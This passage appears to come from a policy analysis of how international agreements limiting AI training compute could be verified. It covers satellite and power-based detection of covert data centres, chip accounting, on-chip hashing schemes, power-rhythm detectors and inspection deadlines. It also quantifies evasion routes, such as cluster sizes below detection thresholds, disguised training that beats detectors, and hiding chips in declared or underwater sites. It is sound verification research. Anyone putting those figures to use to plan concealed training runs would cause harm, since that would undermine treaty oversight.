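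The bombing may still have reduced what Iran could gain from cheating, by destroying equipment. The US director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, but the IAEA can't confirm this. It also hasn't inspected one declared enrichment plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran announced the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, relays a Reuters report from November that the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

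Inspectors also couldn't recover everything by returning to the old sites. They have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and the IAEA says it can't restore its knowledge of how many machines Iran has made. Without a reliable total, inspectors couldn't tell from a count whether Iran had moved some of them to a secret plant.

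## A single hidden data centre: the chance of being noticed

Inspectors went to Natanz in 2003 after an exile group told the press about it. If nobody reveals a hidden data centre, the other parties have to find it by its heat, its electricity use, or the chips and equipment that went into it. Smaller sites leave weaker clues, but they also take longer to finish a training run.

### How large a site a covert run needs

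The table below assumes that each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 operations a second at full speed and that a run achieves 40% of that. It also assumes that power use is proportional to the number of H100-equivalents, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW for 10,000.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
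| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The power figures could be off by half in either direction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 actual H100s would need about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW each, including their servers and network equipment. Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, publishes a map of large AI data centres. Its entry *Anthropic Lake Mariner* describes a site in New York State that runs an estimated 59,000 H100-equivalents on 42 MW, or about 0.7 kW each before cooling.

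A violator willing to wait a year would need about 80 H100-equivalents to reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP, about 800 to reach 10^25, 8,000 to reach 10^26 and 80,000 to reach 10^27, the highest of the proposed limits. Depending on the limit, the other parties must therefore look for something the size of a shipping container or something that uses as much electricity as a large factory. Detection also gets harder as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, the rate given in the first section, a result that needs 10,000 chips running for a month today would need about 1,100 running for a month two years from now.

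A smaller site needs longer to finish a training run, which gives the others more time to find it, so it may not be safer for the violator. Suppose the others have a 10% chance each month of noticing a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents and a 2% chance of noticing one with 1,000. Over a run of 10^25 FLOP, they would have about a 10% chance of noticing the larger site and about a 17% chance of noticing the smaller one. If the monthly chance for the smaller site were 0.5%, the chance over the whole run would be under 5%. Shrinking the site helps the violator only if the monthly chance of discovery falls by a larger proportion than the number of chips.

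### What shows from outside

Satellite surveillance suggests that the chance of discovery does fall that fast somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment best distinguishes it from other buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents to have rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. While 43% of American commercial buildings larger than roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of tall towers beside a small building is therefore unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and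 needs only the kind of air-conditioning unit that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

Infrared images can help reveal a data centre, because one in constant use stays at about the same temperature day and night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this feasible within a year, but doubts that satellites can tell an AI data centre from any other kind. The images are getting sharper, and DataCentreNews UK reports that the satellite company SatVu claims it can take them at 3.5-metre resolution, day and night. Aircraft can take closer images, but only of the outside of the building, and they need permission to fly over it.

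Smaller data centres are also harder to pick out in electricity records. A data centre draws nearly constant power, while most commercial buildings use more by day. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. A hidden site drawing 0.1 MW would blend in with millions of ordinary American businesses. Outsiders would need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, and the records would not show a site that generates its own power.

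After weighing these methods together, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to detect below that.

### The classifier behind the 10 MW limit

The figure rests largely on one piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's (2025) program for recognising data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

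Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large data centres in the sample, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If the sample was small, a program that misses a fair number of large sites could still get a perfect score. A program with a true detection rate of r catches all N sites with probability r^N, so one that catches only 74% of large data centres has a 5% chance of a perfect score on ten of them. For the same 5% chance, the detection rate would have to be 90% with 30 sites and 97% with 100.

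The four misses are also weak evidence. A program that recognised half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range (roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit comes from a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

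The underlying limit is in megawatts, so the number of H100-equivalents it corresponds to also rises as chips become more efficient. At the Lake Mariner rate of 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent, 10 MW of computing equipment provides about 14,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten also do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. That error rate matters a great deal when the program searches a whole country, but little when it examines a building that somebody already suspects.

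### Deliberate concealment

All these estimates assume the owner has not tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They stress that this range is very uncertain. A site at the upper end could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

Baker points out that a state could hide a cluster of unreported chips in a declared data centre, where large cooling equipment and a heavy electricity supply would be expected. Satellites would be of little use there. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for hidden rooms with an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans.

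A covert data centre could also be built underground. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments already have several ways of detecting underground construction. Some rely on vibrations that sensors can pick up only near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search.

In a September 2026 study, Teague and colleagues examine whether a state could conduct a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents in a data centre on the seabed. The computers would sit in sealed steel capsules, with power and data cables to the shore. At 2 MW per capsule, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares. Nobody is known to have built anything close to that size. Microsoft's Project Natick ran a single 240 kW capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a partly submerged Chinese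 data centre near Shanghai was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a serious problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one every half-hour. On land, technicians can reseat a connector or clean dust off an optical fibre. With today's underwater designs, they would have to bring up the whole capsule. A state could instead install many spare parts and connections, but this would take a lot of money and time.

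Once the cluster was running, it would be hard to detect. Teague and colleagues calculate that in a calm lake it would warm the water by about 0.7 to 2.4°C, which should stand out. In most open coastal waters, currents would spread the heat until the change was smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. The cluster's transformers would also hum, but a microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to pick them up. It would therefore usually have to be inside the host's territorial sea, which extends 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound, so the hum would be weak evidence of a data centre.

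Construction would be much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a cluster would need. Satellites can track these ships and monitor the few shipyards that can build large pressure vessels. This would not help if a state had laid the cables before monitoring began, although repair ships would probably keep returning to the site.

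Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would find it much easier to use an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. That seems right, since technicians could walk into either one and neither would need specialised ships. But the study only ranks these sites by difficulty and does not estimate the chance of detecting any of them.

### One site among 100,000 buildings

Suppose that a country has 100,000 industrial buildings and that one of them contains a covert training run. A test based on satellite images recognises a hidden data centre 99% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. That would be an excellent test. It would nonetheless flag about 1,000 innocent buildings, so the chance that any one flagged building was the right one would be

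0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. No government could demand an inspection on that basis.

A second clue helps if it is independent of the first, meaning that innocent buildings flagged by the first clue are no more likely than other innocent buildings to be flagged by the second. The table below adds two more clues, with invented rates. Electricity records flag 90% of hidden data centres and 2% of innocent buildings, and purchases of specialised equipment flag 80% and 5%.

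| A building must match | Innocent buildings left | Chance that the hidden site is still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| Images and electricity records | 20 | 0.89 |
| Images, electricity and purchases | 1 | 0.71 |

If investigators keep only the buildings that match all three clues, the list is short enough to inspect, but there is a 29% chance that it leaves out the hidden site. If they keep every building that matches at least two, the chance of missing the site drops to about 2%, but the list grows to about 170 innocent buildings.

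This trade-off affects the deterrence condition. In the four-step example from the first section, the chances of a request, timely access and proof multiply to 0.58. If the chance of noticing the site is 0.71, the detection probability is about 0.41, and the penalty must be at least 1.4 times the gain from cheating. If the chance of noticing is 0.98, the detection probability rises to about 0.56, and a penalty of 0.8 times the gain is enough. The longer list achieves this only if somebody can check 170 buildings without accusing their owners of cheating.

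The clues are unlikely to be fully independent. Koopmanschap and Barten treat visual detection and power monitoring as independent, and a building disguised against one may well be caught by the other. But their false alarms are likely to overlap. A refrigerated warehouse, for instance, has both large cooling equipment and a steady demand for electricity. If a fifth of the innocent buildings that match the images also match the electricity records, the second clue leaves 200 of them on the list instead of 20.

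The smaller the hidden site, the more buildings investigators have to consider. If they are looking for a 10 MW load and can limit the search to the 1,325 data centres in the upper estimate, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag only about 13 innocent ones. At 0.1 MW, the same rate would flag 10,000 innocent customers for every million that use that much electricity. A small site is also less likely to trigger the test.

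Purchases may be the best of these clues to small sites. Baker and colleagues note that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' documents could expose a buyer. Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs data in the same way. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, adds shell companies, building permits, requests for grid connections and job advertisements. None of these would prove much alone, but a company with no history that was importing servers, upgrading an old warehouse's electricity supply and hiring data-centre staff would deserve a closer look.

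### Tips from insiders

Investigators can do much better if somebody tells them roughly where to look. Epoch AI says that after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, it quickly recognised the buildings in satellite pictures because it knew what Amazon's other sites looked like. In the example above, a tip that named a region with 2% of the country's buildings would by itself cut the 1,000 false alarms from satellite images to 20.

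The chance of a tip depends on how many people know the secret. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 10% with 20 people, 39% with 100 and 92% with 500. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes could work even if a violator split its chips among fairly small clusters.

The 0.5% is a guess, and Iraq's nuclear programme suggests that the true figure can be far lower, since it stayed hidden for a decade despite having 27,000 employees. If there was at least an even chance that nobody would give a useful tip in that decade, and everyone was equally likely to talk, each person's chance of giving one was at most about one in 39,000. At that rate, 500 people would have only about a 1.3% chance of producing a tip. Most Iraqis in the programme probably feared the consequences of talking, and many may not have understood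 what they were working on. Whistleblowers can be one of the strongest ways of noticing a covert run or one of the weakest, depending on how safely people in the suspected country can speak, which a treaty's drafters can only partly influence.

### Counting the chips

Another way to put an upper limit on what a state could hide is to count the world's AI chips and subtract those with a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with data from Epoch AI. They report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. The remaining 4.5 million included 1.12 million that Epoch attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million with other owners, some known and some not. Epoch had identified the buildings that housed about 15% of the 20.2 million.

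The 15% is almost certainly out of date. Epoch AI now covers 96 AI data centres, with a combined 15.1 GW of power capacity for computing equipment. If these were still only 15% of the total, the world total would be about 100 GW. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that all AI chips needed a little over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That total has since grown, so the current share is uncertain, but it must be well above 15%. The map over-represents large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as saying that some sites are too obscure to find, and that many data centres below 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute".

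Most of the chips without a named owner are probably not hidden either. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. The rest belongs to smaller cloud companies, nationally backed projects, research laboratories, businesses that buy their own hardware, and Chinese customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not break the Chinese total down by company, which is an awkward gap for an agreement between the United States and China.

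Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The reasoning is the same as in nuclear material accounting. If every other chip is known to be elsewhere, a hidden data centre can't contain more chips than the number missing.

By itself, this bound rules out very little. A million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days. But a single cluster of that size would be extremely hard to hide from satellites. It would be comparable to Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre by computing power, which draws 946 MW. The two methods work better together, since satellites limit the size of any one hidden site while the chip count limits the total computing power of all hidden sites. A million chips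 could still fill 100 sites of 10,000 each, which matters if a violator can spread one run over many sites.

Investigators would have to account for 99.95% of the 20.2 million chips to rule out even one hidden site with 10,000. Public data are much less accurate than that. Epoch AI builds its totals from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and gives uncertainty ranges. An error of 1% in the world total would be about 200,000 chips, enough for 20 such sites. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although it says these are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

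The bound also assumes that the recorded owners still have their chips and are using them openly, which ownership data can't establish. Epoch does not track which country each chip is in, and it bases its figures mainly on when a manufacturer records a sale, which may be to a company that assembles servers rather than to the final user. A government could order a known company to move some of its chips to a secret site. Those chips would still count among the 15.7 million with an identified owner, so the hidden cluster could be larger than the bound.

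Smuggling creates the same problem. A smuggled chip is already in the world total, because the manufacturer sold it to somebody, but the records may show the wrong owner. Epoch AI separately estimates the number of Nvidia chips smuggled into mainland China in breach of American export controls, and leaves that estimate out of its standard figures for Chinese ownership. Even if smugglers had diverted only one chip in 200, an invented rate, that would be about 100,000 chips, enough for the largest site in the table at the start of this section.

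A government that joined an agreement could improve on public data by opening its companies' records and letting inspectors count the chips. New chips would be easier to account for than old ones, because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, three companies make the high-speed memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the parties track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they need to search for hidden data centres only when the agreement begins.

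That would keep the number of hidden chips constant, but a violator could do more with them as algorithms improved. If algorithms kept improving at the threefold annual rate, 10,000 chips hidden on the first day could do as much two years later as 90,000 could have done at the start.

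## Inside a suspected data centre: what inspectors could prove

Satellite images and chip counts can at best lead inspectors to a building. If the agreement bans undeclared clusters, finding one proves a violation. Inspectors have a harder job when the agreement allows the data centre, because they must establish what its chips have been computing and whether that matches what the owner declared.

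### Why an innocent host might refuse entry

A host may keep inspectors out even if it has nothing illegal to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring involves a trade-off between transparency and security. Each side has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but that information can help the other side attack or coerce it. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would benefit from one. Khrushchev's fear that test-ban inspectors would discover Soviet weakness fits this account.

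In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that two properties of a technology make the problem worse. If outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, inspectors have to look more closely. If it is also deeply integrated into the armed forces and the economy, a close look reveals more that has nothing to do with the agreement. AI chips have both properties. The missiles that American inspectors watched for at Votkinsk, by contrast, were easy to recognise and had no civilian use, so the inspectors could do their job from outside the factory.

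*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and separate from other kinds of computing, and rates both measures as highly feasible. Inspectors would then be less likely to come across unrelated secrets. These measures would do less to protect a host whose secrets are in the AI work itself.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI chips, treats a host's refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent hosts would also refuse. Suppose the other parties think there is an even chance that a site is guilty, and that nine in ten guilty hosts would refuse entry. If no innocent host would refuse, a refusal proves guilt. If three in ten innocent hosts would, a refusal raises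 the chance of guilt only to 75%.

### What inspectors could count

Inside the building, inspectors could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a register. They could roughly check the count against the capacity of the power and cooling equipment. If a hall had 10 MW of cooling but only 2,000 chips, for instance, they would have reason to ask whether other chips had been removed.

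Fast links between thousands of chips also show that a site could host a large training run, because chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. Serving a finished model to users takes much less communication between chips.

From the number of chips and their delivery dates, inspectors could calculate the most computing the site could have done. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If they arrived yesterday, they can't have exceeded even the lowest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors could clear the site. If they have been running for two months, they could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to break a limit of 10^25, but inspectors couldn't prove from the chip count and dates alone that a violation took place.

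An inspector would learn almost nothing about what a running server is doing by looking at it, because the same chips can train a forbidden model, train a permitted one, answer users' questions or simulate the climate. Shavit notes that a model for social benefit and one for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

### What a training run leaves behind

The best evidence would be in the data centre's files. During training, developers normally save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which can take up terabytes each. They may also keep the training data, the code and a log of each step. But companies routinely delete old files to free up storage, and the chips' memory loses its contents when the power goes off. A missing log is therefore weak evidence of a violation.

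Even if inspectors recover a model, they may not be able to tell whether its training broke the compute limit. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train on two trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^25 on 20 trillion. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, a legal run and an illegal one could produce files of the same size. Inspectors could test the model's abilities, but these are only a loose guide to its training compute because algorithms keep improving.

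At Varamin, uranium particles survived the site's demolition and a 16-year delay before inspection. Computing leaves no comparable residue, so most proposals would require the data centre to create a record while it operates.

### Shavit's scheme

Shavit's proposal has three parts, which cover the chips, the owner's records and the supply chain.

Built-in software on each chip would pause the chip's work at random moments and copy the part of the model in its memory. The chip would then compute a hash of that copy, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, since changing the copy would change the hash. It would store the hash or send it to a server the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random so that the owner can't prepare for it.

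The owner would keep a training record for every model, containing the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and a series of checkpoints. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the owner would have to produce the record of the run it came from. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They would start from the earlier one, feed in the recorded data and check whether they reached the later one. Tiny hardware differences make two runs diverge, so the results would only have to match within a set tolerance.

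To protect the owner's secrets, all this would happen on a separate cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. At first the inspectors would receive only hashes of the training record.

The supply-chain part is a directory of who owns each chip. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory, check their serial numbers and logs, and look for signs of tampering. If the owner didn't want inspectors in the data centre, it could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

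The weakest part of the scheme in 2023 was the check on the training record. Shavit built on a method called proof of learning, which other researchers had already fooled with false records. He left a reliable version as an open problem. He also suggested that inspectors keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheat could never be sure a false record would pass.

### From a sample of chips to a detection probability

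Suppose a state owns C = 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a year-long run of about 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, which Shavit assumes, the run needs n = 314 chips. Each chip records a hash on average once every ten days, and inspectors look for hashes from the past 30 days. The chance that a chip in the run has recorded at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−3), or about 0.95. The chance that a randomly chosen chip yields evidence is therefore

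q = (314 / 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.003

If inspectors examine s chips over the year, the detection probability is

p = 1 − (1 − q)^s

Inspectors would need to check 771 chips a year, or about 63 a month, to reach a detection probability of 0.9. If the penalty for cheating equals the gain, the deterrence threshold is a detection probability of 0.5, and checking about 232 chips a year is enough.

A hash from early in the run does not prove that the run passed the limit, because the owner could have stopped before then. Shavit therefore promises this detection probability only for runs that reach at least twice the limit. To enforce a limit of 10^25, inspectors would have to plan for runs half that size, which would double the sample.

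The sample also grows in proportion to the number of chips. For the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data, counting each as one H100, the same calculation gives about 156,000 chip inspections a year. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 156 inspectors could do the work. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

All of this depends on the directory being complete. If it listed only 99,000 of the state's 100,000 chips, the other 1,000 could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 290 days at 40% of full speed. Inspectors who examined every listed chip would not detect the run. Iraq's undeclared buildings showed the same weakness in nuclear accounting.

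Shavit acknowledges that many older chips lack the necessary security features and that governments may not know where they are. He adds that some chips would need exemptions for scientific computing until somebody finds a reliable way to recognise AI training. His guarantee covers only the chips that the owner allows inspectors to monitor, and he hopes that governments could press owners to enrol more over time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building the checks more thoroughly into the hardware, acknowledges the same limitation for data centres outside the scheme.

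### Where workload verification stood in late 2026

By November 2026, researchers had tested sensors on single chips, simulated a sensor for a whole building, and designed a device to record a data centre's traffic. None of this work involved a large working cluster. But the field was growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met that May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

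The best test results come from measuring electric current. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it for 23.4 hours. He trained a detector only on work that an owner might declare (idling, processing users' prompts and generating replies), so that it would flag anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

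If that false-alarm rate held across 10,000 chips, each with its own sensor, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate is based on only one alarm, so it isn't reliable. A real system could combine signals from many chips, but nobody has shown that this would work.

An alarm also means only that the chip did something its owner had not declared. Kimpson's detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared computing unrelated to AI. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

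The detector's reliability depends on the recordings it learns from. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the detector raised an alarm for nearly all the time the chip was idle. If the recordings included training, the detector could miss later training without showing any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector on known training runs.

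Kimpson reports that two other 2026 studies taught their detectors to recognise training itself. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98%. But detection fell as low as 43% when the operator disguised the training, and Kimpson did not test the disguise that had worked best.

A power meter on the whole building would be easier to install than thousands of sensors. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

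The most effective disguise tested hid training in 73% of five-minute readings. Over a full day, the program still caught 87% of the disguised runs, and for nearly all the rest, watching longer would not have helped. In a small experiment, the disguise also nearly doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model. At that rate, a 29-day run would take 56 days, giving the other parties more time to notice it.

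These results come from simulated power readings, because data centres keep the real ones private. The program also responds to any load with a similar rhythm, which could include some ways of processing user requests in bulk. If a site is allowed to train models below the limit, the program would detect this legal training too, without showing how large the run was.

Measuring the amount of computing is harder still, because the energy an operation takes depends on how the chip performs it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing an energy reading could not rule out. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, they put the worst case at 116% of the machines' maximum output in the number format the owner had declared. The figure can exceed 100% because chips run faster in some formats than in others.

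When inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell sharply, to 5.9%. But if the same share applied to a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the hidden work could still reach about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, above the lowest proposed limit.

Another approach is to record what enters and leaves the data centre. In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published a design for a device that would sit on every data link to the outside and send inspectors a hash of all traffic. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to produce the original data in a secure facility, where a rerun would show whether the declared work explained them. If the owner had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would catch it with probability

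1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96

The number of checks doesn't depend on the amount of traffic, which makes the method attractive for large sites. Passive splitters in the optical fibre would let the owner see exactly what the inspectors receive, so neither side would have to trust a chip the other had made.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they estimate that a small engineering team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to get a covertly trained model out through the monitored links, but it would not stop the training run itself. Guards or cameras would be needed to make sure there were no other links, and the device would not cover chips outside the data centre.

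Commercial customers have a related problem, because they can't see whether a company has trained their model properly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to record training in blocks, rerun some of them in a protected part of a processor and compare the results within a tolerance. This could help with the rerunning step in Shavit's scheme. But a customer wants to know that the company did the work it promised, whereas an inspector also has to know that it did nothing else.

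All of these monitoring methods have to be in place before the violation. Inspectors who arrive at an undeclared site will find no trusted meter readings or stored hashes, so they will have to rely on whatever files and equipment the owner has left.

### A cheat who has to stay hidden

None of these methods would catch every violation. Shavit argues that they don't have to, because a state inside an agreement is a "covert adversary", one that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. The term comes from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied protocols that detect cheating with a known probability instead of making it impossible, which can be much more efficient.

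Cankaya has applied the argument to AI agreements. An open attacker can fail many times and keep trying, but a covert cheat loses its cover the first time it is caught. If monitoring has a 10% chance of exposing a violation each month, a year-long violation has a

1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72

chance of exposure. That would deter a state whose gain from cheating is up to about two and a half times the penalty, although no single month's check is reliable.

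The argument is strongest for long runs. At the same monthly rate, a run that finishes in three days has only about a 1% chance of exposure. A state with a very large cluster could therefore risk a single short run, unless monitoring is continuous.

It also assumes that evidence of cheating will be unmistakable. Cankaya himself points out that a mismatched hash could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory. An owner that can plausibly blame a malfunction has little to fear from being flagged, but the agreement will soon collapse if the other side treats every malfunction as a violation.

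Suppose one site in 100 hosts a covert training run, and a monthly check flags 90% of the sites that host one and 5% of those that don't. A flagged site has only about a 15% chance of hosting a run. If the errors are independent from month to month, three flags in a row raise that to 98%. But many innocent causes of a flag persist. Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100's power management produces a slow rhythm that could make a compliant site look as if it were hosting a covert run. If that rhythm triggers the check every month, repeated flags add almost no evidence.

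The detection probability p counts only violations that inspectors can prove. If monitoring flags 60% of covert runs but inspectors can prove only a quarter of those, p is 0.15. The penalty must then be almost six times the gain from cheating to deter it. If inspectors could prove every flagged violation, a penalty of two-thirds of the gain would be enough.

Cankaya proposes testing the equipment thoroughly, listing its common faults and agreeing in advance on increasingly intrusive steps for investigating a flag. This would make it harder to blame a flag on a malfunction. But the later steps would require the owner to reveal more, which brings back Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. An owner with military secrets might prefer to leave a flag unexplained.

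### Inspection deadlines and run times

The table shows how much computing a cluster running at 40% of full speed could do while inspectors waited to enter, under each of three sets of rules.

| Longest wait after notice | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (draft by Scher and colleagues) | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5 days (chemical treaty, including its 108-hour deadline) | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
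| 24 days (2015 Iran deal) | 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Even under the fastest of these rules, the larger cluster could pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP before inspectors entered, and under the others it could pass 10^25. These figures leave out any computing the cluster did before the inspection request.

A meter already in the building could give a much earlier warning. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the program flagged 75% of the best-disguised runs within six hours. By then, 100,000 H100-equivalents would have performed about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the lowest limit, so the parties could stop the run in time only if they acted on the alarm before investigating it.

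Shavit's monthly checks could prove a violation after a run had ended, but by then the owner could have copied the model. He suggests setting the inspectors' threshold at a fraction of the legal limit so that they can catch a run before it ends. Smaller runs use fewer chips, so they are harder to find by sampling. In the example with 100,000 chips, lowering the threshold to a tenth would raise the sample from 771 chips a year to about 7,700.

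## A training run spread over many small sites

Sites with far fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents are hard to spot by satellite, and inspectors can only sample the chips they know about. A violator could exploit both weaknesses by dividing its chips among many small buildings and connecting them over the internet. Ordinary internet links used to be far too slow for this, but since 2023 researchers have published training methods that need much less communication.

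### How separate sites train one model

In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different parts of the data and combine their results after every step. The results include an adjustment for every parameter, so they are about as large as the model. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), each exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take eight days over a typical home connection, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

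The newer methods make these exchanges rare. In DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, every site starts with an identical copy of the model. Each site trains its copy on its own data for up to 500 steps, then reports how much each parameter has changed. In the simplest version, the sites average these changes, add the average to the original copy and continue training from the result. If a parameter starts at 0.50 and two sites change it to 0.46 and 0.40, the average change is −0.07, so both continue from 0.43. Exchanging results every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 500, and compression can cut it further.

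The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of two good copies can be worse than either. This loss of quality grows with the number of sites and shrinks as models get larger.

### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several data centres from communities that pool chips over the internet. A run of the first kind is no easier to hide than one in a single data centre. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, for example, about a dozen sites share a 10-gigawatt run, or more than 800 MW each. The community projects are a better guide to a covert run, although they operate in public.

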